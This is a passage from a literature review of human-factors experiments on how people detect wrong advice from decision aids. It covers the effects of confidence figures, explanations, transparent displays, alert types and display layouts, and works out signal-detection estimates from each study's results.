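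Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared the conditions with a one-sentence explanation of the recommendation. One explanation called the heating risky and the acceleration and landing figures particularly bad. When the aid was wrong, the explanation cited charts that were ambiguous or contradicted the recommendation, so a careful reader could have found the error from it. The analysis covered 180 people, including participants from the earlier experiments.

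Participants who saw the conditions, the explanation or both made the correct final decision about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who saw neither. Always following the aid would have been correct 60% of the time. People who saw only the explanation changed their minds to match the aid slightly more often than those who saw the conditions, but made about as many correct decisions.

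These averages give a rough false-alarm rate. If people who saw the conditions rejected 60% of the wrong advice and made 80% of their decisions correctly, they must have accepted about 93% of the right advice, because 0.6 × 93% + 0.4 × 60% is about 80%. They would then have rejected about 7% of the right advice, which is their false-alarm rate, and their d′ would be about 1.7. This is close to the estimate for people who received three readings from the reconnaissance robot, but the two tasks are too different for the similarity to establish a general rate.

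According to Srivastava and Feigh, participants who were shown neither conditions nor explanations averaged only about three seconds per decision. If that figure is right, many of them can hardly have read six charts, and some of the benefit of the other displays may have come from slowing people down.

Both papers claim that the conditions helped people recognise when the aid would fail, but the researchers inferred this from how often people agreed with the aid. They did not ask participants to name the weather in which it failed. Participants also received no feedback during the ten decisions, so they had little chance to learn the pattern from experience. A person can reject several bad recommendations because the charts look dangerous, without noticing that the aid fails in one type of weather.

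### What readings and a probability each reveal

The robot's stated confidence was useful because it could fall when the camera and microphone disagreed. In a made-up example, half of the buildings contain gunmen. The robot's software assumes that the camera misses 15% of gunmen and falsely reports them in 10% of the other buildings. It also assumes, correctly, that the microphone picks up a suspicious conversation in 60% of buildings with gunmen and 20% of those without, and a friendly one otherwise. But the camera is dead and always reports no gunmen.

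The robot divides the odds of gunmen by six for each "no gunmen" report, because its software is programmed with the assumption that this report occurs in 15% of buildings with gunmen and 90% of those without. A suspicious conversation triples the odds, and a friendly one halves them. A correct calculation would leave out the dead camera's report.

| Conversation | Robot's message | Correct chance that the building is safe |
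|---|---|---|
| Friendly | Safe, 92% | 67% |
| Suspicious | Safe, 67% | 25% |

A person who wears the gear whenever the displayed confidence is below 75% will be protected in 60% of the buildings with gunmen. Someone who sees the readings instead, and wears the gear whenever the conversation is suspicious, will make the same decisions. The robot calculates its confidence from the readings, so the figure adds no evidence about the building to what the readings provide. But it reflects how accurate the software assumes each sensor to be, which the person may not know, and it saves the person the work of combining the readings. This may be why the two displays led to similar results in the 2016 experiment.

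In the other 40% of buildings with gunmen, neither display gives a warning. The camera and microphone both suggest that the building is safe, and the robot shows 92% confidence. To catch these errors, the person would need to already know that the camera was unreliable.

Once a person has entered some buildings, the readings can help them identify a faulty sensor. Someone who finds gunmen after seeing only "Safe, 67%" learns that the robot was wrong, but with the readings they also learn that the camera failed to detect the gunmen. A working camera would miss gunmen in three such buildings in a row only about once in 300 times, so three misses strongly suggest that the camera is faulty. The person can then disregard its reports even when they agree with the microphone's. Wang and colleagues likewise note that people cannot tell from a confidence figure that the camera is causing the errors.

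No experiment on the reconnaissance robot tested this advantage. In 2016, some participants saw the readings, but the researchers did not ask them which part had failed. In 2018, the researchers asked that question, but the students saw no readings. If people saw both the readings and the robot's confidence, a drop in confidence might prompt them to examine the readings, or they might act on the confidence number and ignore the readings, as the students' lower repair scores suggest.

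The confidence figure was also more useful in these missions because the robot was often less confident when it was wrong. The software could not represent a lasting sensor failure, although Wang and colleagues planned to add this so that the robot could lose confidence in its vision system after each missed danger. With that change, the displayed confidence in the example would begin to fall after a few misses, even in buildings where the microphone picked up only friendly conversation.

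## Experiments that add or vary a confidence figure

People who worked with the reconnaissance robot knew little about a building beyond what the robot reported, so a drop in its stated confidence was valuable to them. Many users of decision aids have evidence of their own, and a confidence figure is useful to them only if it adds to that evidence. In some of the experiments below, the figure changes from case to case, and the researchers record whether people follow the advice more often when the figure is high. This shows whether people use the figure, but to find out whether it helps them reject wrong advice, researchers also need a comparison group that works without it.

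### Higher confidence and less checking

Salvador and Sundstrom (1994), in *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, trained people to diagnose faults in a network. The participants then accepted or rejected diagnoses from an automated system, which displayed a probability with each one. Before deciding, they could look up information about the network's performance. The higher the probability, the more likely they were to accept a diagnosis, even a wrong one. They also examined fewer pieces of information when the probability was high. If a faulty sensor leaves the probability too high, people are therefore less likely to open the readings that contradict the advice.

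*The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (Spain and Bliss, 2009) reports an experiment in which 41 students saw simulated radar images for one second each and decided whether each contained a hidden target. After each image disappeared, an aid displayed its confidence that a target was present, as 25%, 50% or 75%. These figures were accurate, since 25% of the images rated 25% contained a target, and likewise for 50% and 75%.

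With high-quality images, the students reported a target in 34%, 52% and 77% of cases, close to the displayed figures. Their false reports on empty images rose from 26% at the lowest confidence to 63% at the highest, compared with 36% when they had no aid. The share of real targets they found, calculated from these totals, was about 59% at the lowest confidence and 81% at the highest. The resulting d′ was roughly 0.9 when the aid showed 25% and 0.6 when it showed 50% or 75%, so a higher figure made the students more willing to answer "target" but did not help them distinguish images with targets from empty ones.

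At both extremes, 25% and 75%, participants were right about 70% of the time. They would have been right 75% of the time if they had ignored the images and always answered "no target" at 25% and "target" at 75%.

People also relied more on the same confidence figure when the aid had a better reputation. Spain and Bliss told some students that the aid was highly advanced and others that it was obsolete, although its figures were equally accurate for both groups. When the images were low quality and the aid displayed 50% confidence, students who were told it was advanced falsely reported targets in 68% of empty images, compared with 58% for those who were told it was obsolete.

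### Pilots and an icing aid

In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested pilots with a neural-network aid for dealing with ice in flight. Some pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw a graph of how its confidence changed with the situation. Pilots who saw the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, point out how informative that graph was. The aid was right in 89% of cases when its confidence was high and only 25% when it was low. At low confidence, a pilot could be right three times out of four by doing the opposite of what the aid advised. Pilots commonly reported always rejecting low-confidence advice. This policy let them reject wrong advice without working out what had gone wrong, but they also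 rejected the low-confidence advice that was right.

### A strength rating that made no difference

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared an aid that gave only an answer with one that also rated the strength of its evidence. Participants looked at images of random blue and orange dots and decided which colour was more common. The task was hard because the split was 52 to 48. Before each image appeared, an aid that was right 93% of the time gave its answer.

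In the first of three experiments, the aid's answer came with a rating, as in "Orange 2.14", and participants knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right. The second experiment left out the rating, and the third restored it and added points for correct answers. Each analysis included 36 people, who also judged some images without the aid.

The aid raised d′ by 0.48, 0.55 and 0.58 in the first, second and third experiments, so there was no credible evidence that the rating helped. People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but would have scored 93% by copying the aid's answers.

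Bartlett and McCarley compared these results with seven models of how a person might combine two judgments. The table shows how far each model's predicted d′ was above or below people's actual d′ in the combined data from all three experiments.

| Model | What the person does | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages the aid's evidence with their own, giving more weight to the more sensitive source | +1.00 |
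| Uniform weighting | Averages the two with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Optimal contingent criterion | Shifts their own criterion by the ideal amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "blue" only if both judge the image blue | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to the more sensitive of the two | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Sides with the aid in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
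| Coin flip | Settles each disagreement at random | −0.27 |

Only the two weighting models use the strength rating, and optimal weighting reaches the theoretical bound on combined sensitivity. People fell far short of both models. Probability matching came closest to their overall sensitivity, but it predicted a much stronger lean towards the aid's answers than they showed. Bartlett and McCarley think it more plausible that people shifted their criterion in the right direction but not far enough. In the fitted model, the shift was about half the ideal size. A rival model, in which each person defers to the aid at their own fixed rate, fitted equally well, but only if those rates were spread evenly from never to always.

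Based on the fitted criteria, a typical participant would have rejected about 70% of the aid's wrong answers, while an ideal user of the yes/no aid would have rejected only about 46%. The ideal user still does better overall because they reject only about 1% of the right answers, whereas participants must have rejected about 8% of them to score 90%. When an aid is this reliable, people can catch more of its errors and still make worse decisions overall.

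### Transparency and confidence in the same task

Tatasciore and colleagues varied the confidence information and how much reasoning the aid displayed. Their 131 students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The weights of these factors varied between missions, and conditions such as rain could change the vehicles' scores. The aid recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time.

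About half of the students also saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 60% and 90%, which were the true accuracy rates. All the students completed 100 missions with a basic display and 100 with a transparent one, which had bar charts of the scores the aid calculated and the conditions it considered.

When the aid was wrong, it had missed a relevant condition, miscalculated its effect, or both. The transparent display made these mistakes visible; for example, a rain symbol might appear on the map but not above the matching bar. In 10% of the missions where the recommendation was right, the aid made a mistake that didn't affect the result, so students who rejected the advice whenever they found a mistake would sometimes be wrong.

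| Display | Confidence shown | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None | 85% | 72% |
| Basic | Either label (average) | 87% | 72% |
| Basic | "Somewhat" | 85% | 74% |
| Basic | "Highly" | 89% | 62% |
| Transparent | None | 91% | 73% |
| Transparent | Either label (average) | 91% | 73% |
| Transparent | "Somewhat" | 89% | 75% |
| Transparent | "Highly" | 93% | 67% |

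The labels affected what people did in each mission, but students who saw them did no better overall than students who didn't. Transparency increased d′ from about 1.8 to 2.15, and students decided about a second faster. They accepted more of the right advice but rejected no more of the wrong advice, even though the display contained the evidence of each mistake.

The experiment also tested whether a drop in confidence might prompt people to examine the information behind the advice, which the robot studies had left open. If so, the "somewhat" label should have helped most on the transparent display, which gave students more to examine. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students took about a second longer with that display, but they rejected only slightly more of the wrong advice (75%, compared with 74% on the basic display). Tatasciore and colleagues found no sign that the confidence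 label and the transparent display worked better together.

### Ships on a collision course

In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) had 56 students steer a simulated ship away from another vessel. Sixteen seconds into each scene, an aid recommended turning left, turning right or staying on course. Eight of its 32 recommendations to turn were wrong. Half the students also saw a confidence figure, which ranged from 65% to 80% and was lower when it was harder to tell which turn was safer.

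Students with the confidence figure rejected 39% of the wrong recommendations, and those without it rejected 49%. The difference was not significant, but with about 28 people per group and eight errors per person, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. Both groups accepted about three-quarters of the right recommendations. These averages give a d′ of only about 0.4 with the figure and 0.6 without it.

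The students followed 81% of the recommendations in the easiest cases and 64% in the hardest, where the displayed confidence was lowest. But these averages include students who saw no confidence figure. Students may have followed the aid less in hard cases because they had learned from the feedback after each scene that it was often wrong there, the explanation Pharmer and colleagues favour. So a fall in compliance at low confidence doesn't prove that people are responding to the figure.

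Explaining the aid's method beforehand may have had more effect. In another experiment, Pharmer and colleagues told 72 students that the aid took account of the rules of navigation, under which a ship should normally turn right and pass behind the other. These students followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 85% in an older study whose aid did not take account of them. But this compares separate studies, and the aid's formula changed along with the instructions, so the explanation may not have caused the drop.

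### Why following the aid less often doesn't improve accuracy

In the uncrewed-vehicle study, the students clearly used the labels but made the right choice about as often without them. With the basic display, they chose correctly in about 82% of missions without labels and 83% with labels. With the transparent display, the figure was just under 87% either way.

The labels changed the students' response criterion. When the aid was only somewhat confident, the students took longer and caught more of its errors, but they also rejected more of its good advice, and their d′ was not significantly higher.

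Even perfect use of the labels would have helped the students only a little. Suppose a student chooses the right vehicle 83% of the time unaided, about the average in the practice missions, and makes errors unrelated to the aid's. If the student knows only that the aid is right 75% of the time and weighs its advice ideally, they will be right in about 86.5% of missions. Knowing whether the aid is 60% or 90% likely to be right raises that to 88.1%. An experiment with about 65 people in each group could easily miss this gain of 1.6 percentage points.

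The gain is small because the advice is more likely right than wrong at both levels of confidence. The label can change a decision only when the student's own evidence contradicts the advice and is moderately strong. In the icing experiment, low-confidence advice was usually wrong, so the confidence figure alone could reverse a decision. If the aid in that experiment showed high and low confidence equally often, the same ideal student would improve from 83% to 89%.

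People also adjust to the displayed confidence less than they should. An ideal student would reject 77% of wrong advice at "somewhat confident" and 42% at "highly confident". On the basic display, the real students rejected 74% and 62%. Their response criterion moved by about a third of the ideal amount, less than the half that Bartlett and McCarley found after yes/no answers. The confidence figure could have added at most 1.6 points, and it will add less when people underuse it.

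### Likelihood alarms and competing tasks

A likelihood alarm grades its alerts by certainty. For example, it might have a "potentially too high" level between "ok" and "too high". Bartlett and McCarley cite several studies in which graded alerts improved performance, including a 1988 study by Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz that used four levels. They also cite studies that found no benefit. They list a 2014 experiment by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk among the failures, but Tatasciore and colleagues list it among the successes.

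Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that competing tasks may explain the conflict. In the studies where grading helped, participants also had a second task that wasn't automated. A busy person can't check everything, so a figure that shows which advice to check should be more valuable.

However, Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, gave student pilots a second task too. The pilots performed a tracking task similar to controlling an aircraft while an alert helped them watch for conflicts with other traffic. The study varied the number of alert levels, among other features. Bartlett and McCarley count it among the studies that found no benefit from grading, so a second task is evidently not enough by itself to make grading helpful.

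It may still affect where a benefit appears. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, gave 60 students two tasks on separate screens. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and they could switch to four drone photographs to look for a person who counted as a threat. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and each switch took half a second. An automatic detector sounded an alert when it found a threat and otherwise stayed silent. Its overall accuracy was 74% in one block and 90% in another.

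Each student saw one of three kinds of figure throughout a block:

| Kind of figure | Less reliable detector | More reliable detector |
|---|---|---|
| Overall chance that the detector is right | 74% | 90% |
| Predictive values: chance of a threat after an alert / chance of no threat after silence | 54% / 92% | 78% / 97% |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates: chance of an alert if there is a threat / chance of silence if there is none | 87% / 69% | 93% / 89% |

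The figure did not significantly affect how accurately students detected threats, but it did affect how often they accepted the detector's silence without looking at the photographs. Students who saw predictive values did this in 84% of silent trials with the less reliable detector, compared with 47% for those who saw the overall accuracy and 38% for those who saw hit and correct-rejection rates. Students who saw predictive values or overall accuracy also did better at the joystick task and earned more total points than those who saw hit and correct-rejection rates.

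In this case, a suitable figure helped by saving time for other work. An experiment with a single task would not detect this benefit unless it measured speed. However, Du and colleagues did not test a group without a figure, so their results only compare the figures with one another. Results may have been poorer with hit and correct-rejection rates because those figures were confusing, rather than because the others helped.

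Checking less often also limited how many missed threats the students could catch. Du and colleagues don't report these cases separately, but a student who neither looked nor reported anything could not have caught one. If the students looked about as often when the detector had missed a threat as in other silent trials, those shown predictive values could have caught at most about 16% of the missed threats, and those shown hit and correct-rejection rates at most about 62%. The detector missed only two threats in the 50 trials, so less checking was reasonable. But if it had failed and gone silent, the students who trusted its silence most would have been the least likely to look.

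### Time to check the advice

None of these experiments varied how long people had to check the advice, so the evidence on time is indirect. In the dot task, people could look at each image for as long as they liked. In the uncrewed-vehicle task, they had up to 25 seconds and usually took about 11. In the ship task, they had eight seconds after receiving the recommendation to pause the scene and choose a course. A confidence figure did not improve accuracy in any of the three tasks, with or without a time limit.

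Looking longer at a mixture of dots may reveal little, but a student with extra time can work through the uncrewed-vehicle charts and find the missing condition. The students had 14 seconds to spare and still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. They may not have thought further checking was worthwhile, or they may have checked and missed the mistake, as some participants did in the life-support experiments.

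### Whether the figures were accurate and informative

Poor calibration could explain the result of the ship experiment. The table shows how the displayed confidence compared with the aid's true accuracy.

| Difficulty | Displayed confidence | Recommendations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75–80% | 100% |
| Moderate | 70–74% | 73% |
| Difficult | 65–69% | 59% |

The true rates differed by 41 points, but the displayed figures differed by at most 15. A student who took the figures literally would have expected about one in four or five easy recommendations to be wrong, but none were. The figures did contain useful information, but students could use it fully only after learning what the numbers meant in practice, and 40 scenes gave them little chance to learn.

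But good calibration didn't help in the uncrewed-vehicle study, where the labels matched the true rates exactly and the students knew what the labels meant. It seems to matter more how far the figure separates right advice from wrong. The gap between high and low confidence was 64 points in the icing experiment and 30 in the uncrewed-vehicle study, which fits their different results.

McGuirl and Sarter's icing experiment tested pilots, while most of the others tested students with no experience of the task. Training may influence how people respond to advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public the same target-identification task, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than people of similar age and education. However, the confidence figure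 in the icing experiment was unusually informative, which could explain the result without any difference in expertise.

### What kind of figure people see

Some figures require more work from the user than others. Du and colleagues give the example of an airport scanner that detects 95% of threats and correctly clears 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then among 10,000 bags it flags 95 of the 100 threats and 495 of the 9,900 harmless bags. The chance that an alarm is real is 95/590, or 16%. A screener who mistakes the 95% hit rate for the probability of a threat will badly overestimate the danger. Hit rates served the students poorly because the students would have had to combine them with an estimate of how common threats were.

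Displayed confidence already applies to the recommendation on the screen, so it avoids that problem, but it can still be hard to interpret. Bartlett and McCarley did not explain the scale of their strength rating, so participants had no way to know what the numbers meant. Under the statistical model that generated the ratings, 2.14 meant odds of about 600 to 1 that the aid was right, and 0.2 meant odds of less than 2 to 1.

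According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the same researchers tried clearer formats in a 2019 follow-up, displaying the aid's certainty as odds, such as 39:1, or as a percentage, but neither improved people's use of the aid. Du and colleagues describe a similar failure in a simulated sonar task, where rings around each signal showed how likely it was to be a target. People probably need a suitable figure, but they can understand a probability and still give it too little weight.

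### Where the wrong advice came from

None of the results above isolates advice that was wrong because a sensor reported false data. In the radar, dot and drone experiments, the researchers set in advance how often the aid would be wrong, and it made only classification errors. Unlike a frozen sensor, a misclassified image does not affect the aid's advice about the next image.

The ship experiment also used programmed errors. Pharmer and colleagues compare them to errors that rough seas or imperfect position and heading data might cause on a real ship, but the students' screen showed both vessels correctly. On a real bridge, the same bad data could also misplace the other vessel on the display.

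The uncrewed-vehicle study comes closest to testing bad input, because its aid sometimes left out a condition it should have considered. This resembles a lost signal, and students could check the aid against an accurate map. In other missions, the aid considered the right conditions but miscalculated their effect, which an input-output check could reveal. Tatasciore and colleagues combined the two kinds of error in their results, so it's unclear whether students were better at noticing missing information or miscalculations. The network and icing results also don't separate bad measurements from bad reasoning.

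In most of these experiments, advice given with lower confidence was also more likely to be wrong. A sensor fault can break that link by leaving the aid confident when it is wrong. In the five missions in each block where the aid was highly confident and wrong, students with the basic display rejected 62% of its advice, compared with 72% of all wrong advice among students who saw no label. If a fault made the aid highly confident in all of its wrong advice, the label might therefore reduce the share of errors people caught by about ten percentage points. The reduction would be greater for anyone who used the label as the designers intended, since the ideal student described earlier would catch only 42%.

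## Studies of which cues people look at and use

Someone who rejects wrong advice may have found a contradictory reading, may distrust the aid in general or may have guessed. Researchers have tried to tell these explanations apart by tracking people's eyes, logging the information they open and asking for their reasons. The results suggest that people readily catch a recommendation that contradicts a reading in front of them. There is weaker evidence that they use other cues, such as disagreement between sources, implausible output or an aid's past errors, and some results show people ignoring these cues.

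### Data from the wrong ramp

*Coping with Unreliable Automation* (Morar, 2018), a University of Birmingham thesis, describes three experiments based on a traffic control room in Grenoble. Traffic lights on the ramps leading to a main road control the rate at which cars can join it. An aid recommends raising, lowering or keeping a ramp's rate, and a person decides.

In the first experiment, the screen had four panels: a graph of recent traffic on one ramp, a map, a diagram of 17 ramps, and the recommendation with buttons to accept or challenge it. Participants had to accept the recommendation only if it followed from the graph (an input-output check) and all four panels referred to the same ramp (a cross-check). A mismatched ramp represented corrupt data from a failed sensor. Each of the four combinations of passing and failing these checks occurred in eight of the 32 trials.

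The 16 students in the analysis and three traffic managers generally challenged recommendations that contradicted the graph. When the recommendation fitted the graph but the panels showed different ramps, the managers and three of the students still challenged it almost every time. The other 13 students did so in only about one trial in eight on average. A student who checked every recommendation against the graph without error but never compared the ramps would have been right in 75% of trials. The students scored between 69% and 100%.

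The instructions called for this cross-check, which took only a glance. Morar suggests that the students expected the aid to make mistakes in choosing a rate, which is hard, rather than in using the right data, which is easy. Another suggested explanation is "satisfaction of search", in which doctors reading medical images stop looking once they have found one abnormality. This fits the students only loosely, because they seem to have stopped after a check that found nothing wrong. Some may have misunderstood the rule, as one participant whom Morar excluded had misunderstood the task.

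Morar recorded the eye movements of seven students, five from the less accurate group and two from the accurate group. In a typical trial, both groups looked at nearly all the panels. The less accurate students spent much more time on the graph than on the map or the diagram, while the accurate students divided their time about equally among the three. This is consistent with the idea that the less accurate students neglected the cross-check, but two students are too few to establish how people who check accurately behave.

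The thesis also reports that the accurate students switched between panels seven times when they correctly accepted a recommendation and only twice when they wrongly accepted one. Morar takes this as a sign that they adapted their strategy to each trial. But the three most accurate students made only one error in their 96 decisions combined, so the figure for wrong acceptances can be based on at most one trial.

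### Giving an answer and a reason

Morar's second experiment used the same two kinds of failure, with an aid that was right in either 25% or 81% of trials. Nineteen students completed every condition. This time, participants entered their own answer before or after seeing the aid's, then chose between the two.

With the less reliable aid, a quarter of the trials had a mismatched ramp but a recommendation that fitted the graph. Because the students were right in 90% of all trials, they must have caught at least about 60% of these mismatches. In the first experiment, the 16 students together caught only about 30%. Having to produce an answer may have made the students examine the panels more closely, but other differences between the experiments could also explain the improvement.

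The students averaged 94% with the more reliable aid. Given these scores, they followed at most about 13% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid and 32% from the more reliable one. These limits are approximate because Morar excluded the slowest 11 to 12% of trials, which may have included some of the most careful checks.

In half of the trials, the students also had to select a reason for their answer on a form, and the aid gave a reason for its own. Median decision time rose from 6.0 to 9.5 seconds, but accuracy did not improve. When the more reliable aid answered first, median accuracy fell from 100% to 94%, a difference of one trial in 16. Some students said afterwards that they had treated the form as a separate task. Morar analysed how giving a reason affected performance but not which reasons the students gave, so the experiment doesn't show which cues they believed they were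 using.

*Joint human-automation decision making in road traffic management* (Morar and Baber, 2017), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports that performance depended on whether the person or the aid answered first. The later thesis found no such effect.

### Putting related readings together

After the first experiment, Morar suggested that people might notice disagreements more easily if related information appeared in one place. The third experiment tested part of this idea with 24 people and two layouts. In the older layout, each ramp's figures were in a separate window, and participants had to click to open the camera view. The newer layout showed the figures on the map beside the ramp and opened the camera view automatically. The aid was right in 20%, 50% or 80% of trials, but every error was a wrong recommendation, and none involved mismatched ramps.

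The newer layout cut the median time per trial from 14.3 to 10.1 seconds. Most of the reduction came before participants pressed a button marked "Act", which revealed the possible answers. The median length of this period, which Morar calls information gathering, fell from 7.1 to 2.6 seconds. After pressing the button, however, participants took about a second longer to submit an answer with the newer layout. They may still have been reading, so the time of the click may not be when they finished checking.

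Accuracy did not differ significantly between the layouts. With the newer one, however, median accuracy was 85% when the aid was usually wrong and 95% when it was usually right, while reliability had no significant effect with the older one. Morar suggests that people may check the aid less carefully when everything is in one place. The evidence for this is weak, because each block had only ten trials, so the gap amounts to one trial, and a significant effect with only one layout doesn't show that the layouts differ. The experiment gives good evidence that layout affects speed, but none about whether it helps people find a faulty sensor. The air traffic experiment is more relevant to that question, because links between two parts of the display helped people trace a false position.

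### Wrong alerts and missing alerts

An alert is a cue because it gives the person something to check. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once. They failed to notice the automation's misses about 2.5 times as often as its false alarms, and they caught fewer failures when their workload was high.

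*Near-Perfect Automation* reports a similar difference when failures were very rare. Seventy-three people watched three automated search feeds for 40 minutes, during which the automation made one miss and one false alarm. Only 34% identified the miss, while 67% identified the false alarm.

Together, these experiments give fairly strong evidence that people catch a false alarm more easily than a miss. A false alarm directs attention to a place where the person can see that nothing is there. After a miss, the display looks normal, so the person can catch the error only if they are already searching. A gas sensor that jumps to 90 ppm and sets off an alarm should be easier to catch than one that stays at 2 ppm while gas builds up, although neither experiment tested faulty sensors.

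### Output that looks wrong

A strange recommendation, or strange data behind it, may also make people suspicious. *Misplaced Trust* (Suresh, Lao and Liccardi, 2020) tested this with 175 adults, who told similar animals apart and judged which of two photographs showed more people. A machine-learning system gave recommendations for most of the questions. The researchers divided its wrong recommendations into ordinary and abnormal ones. A wrong recommendation counted as abnormal in the crowd task if a photograph was dark, blurry or otherwise flawed, and in the animal task if the system gave both animals very low and nearly equal probabilities.

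The table shows how often people rejected each kind of recommendation. The d′ values are calculated from these averages, with rejections of wrong advice counted as hits and rejections of right advice as false alarms.

| Task | Right advice rejected | Ordinary wrong advice rejected | Abnormal wrong advice rejected | d′, ordinary errors | d′, abnormal errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 9% | 15% | 28% | 0.3 | 0.8 |
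| Crowds | 10% | 30% | 41% | 0.8 | 1.1 |

People rejected significantly more of the abnormal advice in both tasks, but they still accepted most of it. When the system was wrong but its recommendation was hidden, the same people chose the right animal 58% of the time and the right crowd 71% of the time. Many people evidently gave up a right answer when they saw a wrong recommendation.

The crowd result suggests that people can use the visible quality of a sensor input, such as the darkness of a photograph, as a cue. The animal result is harder to explain, because the low probabilities appeared only in an explanatory video. Each participant had to watch the video for some questions, could choose whether to watch it for others, and had no video for the rest. Watching it did not generally lead people to reject abnormal advice more often. In the animal task, the groups with better scores in maths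 and logic rejected more abnormal advice after watching, but the difference was significant in only one of those groups.

The displayed probability therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the effect. People may have responded to something unusual in the animal pictures, or the abnormal questions may have been easier to answer without help. Suresh and colleagues checked that the questions with right and wrong recommendations were equally difficult, but this comparison grouped ordinary and abnormal errors together. Videos about the system's design, training data and past accuracy did not help people reject wrong advice either.

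*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) measured how severely people judge different errors. In each of three experiments, 33 people saw pictures taken near railway tracks, alongside copies that highlighted in red everyone a simulated AI system had supposedly detected. They rated the system's performance from 0 to 100 and explained each rating in writing.

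In the first experiment, the average rating was 95 when the system had highlighted everyone, 66 when it had missed someone who was hard to see, and 54 when it had missed someone in plain sight. Implausible errors lowered ratings more than plausible ones, but most of the drop, 29 of 41 points, occurred even when the error was plausible.

The position of the missed person mattered more. When the missed person was hard to see, the rating was 36 if they were on the tracks just in front of the train and 82 if they were far away and off the tracks. Participants had been told that the system only detected people and could not judge danger. Position may also account for some of the apparent effect of implausibility, because the missed people in plain sight tended to be closer to the train. The usual pattern reversed when the missed person was directly in front of the train, with a rating of 45 if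 they were in plain sight and 36 if they were hard to see.

Participants' written explanations also suggest that position was important. They mentioned that someone was on the tracks in 14% of trials and how far someone was from the train in 15%. They mentioned how easy people were to perceive in only 6% of trials, and their own difficulty in seeing people in 4%.

Participants also praised the system for highlighting distant people they couldn't yet make out. The system made no false alarms in that experiment, so this trust did no harm. The next experiment included false alarms, but the ratings for perfect detection stayed at 95. People may therefore see an output they cannot verify as a sign of superior ability when it could equally be a mistake.

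In the second experiment, participants gave false alarms an average rating of 79, compared with 65 for misses of people who were hard to see. People may notice false alarms more readily, as Foroughi and colleagues found, yet consider them less serious. Müller's ratings measure how serious people consider the errors. Participants had the original picture beside the highlighted one, so the experiments don't show how often they would have noticed an implausible error while doing another job.

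### The aid's past errors

In the life-support experiment, students who saw the aid fail early checked it more thoroughly afterwards. Morar argues that people can also learn how reliable an aid is without being told which of its recommendations were wrong. The main evidence is that people's answers matched the aid's about as often as the aid was right.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a person ignores the aid but is right as often as the participants in the layout experiment, who averaged 84%, 86% and 92% at the three levels of reliability. Suppose also that, of the three possible answers, the person chooses the two wrong ones equally often. With the least reliable aid, the person's answer would match the aid's in 0.2 × 84% + 0.8 × 16% × ½, or 23%, of trials.

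| Aid's reliability | Participants' answers that matched the aid's | Expected matches for someone who ignores the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 23% |
| 50% | 49% | 47% |
| 80% | 78% | 74% |

The participants matched the aid only slightly more often than this imaginary person, so the match rates are weak evidence of whether they were tracking its reliability. Their accuracy improved when the aid was better, which suggests that the aid influenced them. But their accuracy would have improved in the same way if they had given its advice a small, constant weight and never noticed how reliable it was.

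The choice between answers in Morar's second experiment has a similar problem. Students chose their own answer over the aid's more often when the aid was unreliable. But the two answers matched about three times as often with the more reliable aid, so students had more chances to credit the aid without changing their decision.

Foroughi and colleagues recorded eye movements and found evidence that people don't closely track how reliable each display is. The three displays were right 70%, 85% and 95% of the time, so the worst was wrong six times as often as the best. Participants nevertheless divided their attention about equally among the displays and detected failures at much the same rate on each. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people tend to trust or distrust a whole system instead of judging each part separately. If people treat sensors the same way, one sensor's poor record may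 not lead them to check it more. However, participants may have noticed the difference in reliability and still looked at the displays equally because a regular sweep was easier.

*The effect of known decision support reliability on outcome quality* (Starke and Baber, 2020) examined the effect of telling people how reliable an aid is. Thirty-six people looked for financial fraud, first alone and then with an aid that highlighted important information sources. The researchers told separate groups that the aid was 100%, 90% or 80% reliable, and gave a fourth group no figure.

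Only the group whose aid was 100% reliable systematically followed it. Their median accuracy rose to 100%, while their decision time and the number of sources they looked at fell by half. In the other groups, the aid had little effect on where people looked, and people's decisions were less accurate than the aid. A person who knew that the aid was 90% reliable would have done better to copy it. With only about nine people in each group, the study could not reliably detect small differences between the effects of 80% and 90% reliability.

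Looking at fewer sources did not hurt the people who trusted the perfect aid. If a faulty sensor had made the aid wrong, the sources they skipped might have revealed the problem. The study did not test this, but it gives direct evidence that a claim of perfect reliability can make people search less for contrary evidence.

Morar argues against displaying an aid's confidence, partly because people can judge reliability for themselves and partly because an aid can be confident in a result based on corrupt data. The point about corrupt data applies directly to sensor faults. The claim that people can judge reliability relies heavily on the match rates. None of the three traffic experiments displayed confidence, so they did not compare it with the thesis's preferred alternative of showing the data or reasons behind a recommendation.

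### Looking at a reading without understanding it

An eye tracker records where a person's gaze points. To find a faulty sensor, the person must also take in the sensor's reading, remember it long enough to compare it with another, and realise what the difference means. If the person fails at any of these later steps, the gaze record can look the same as it would for a successful check.

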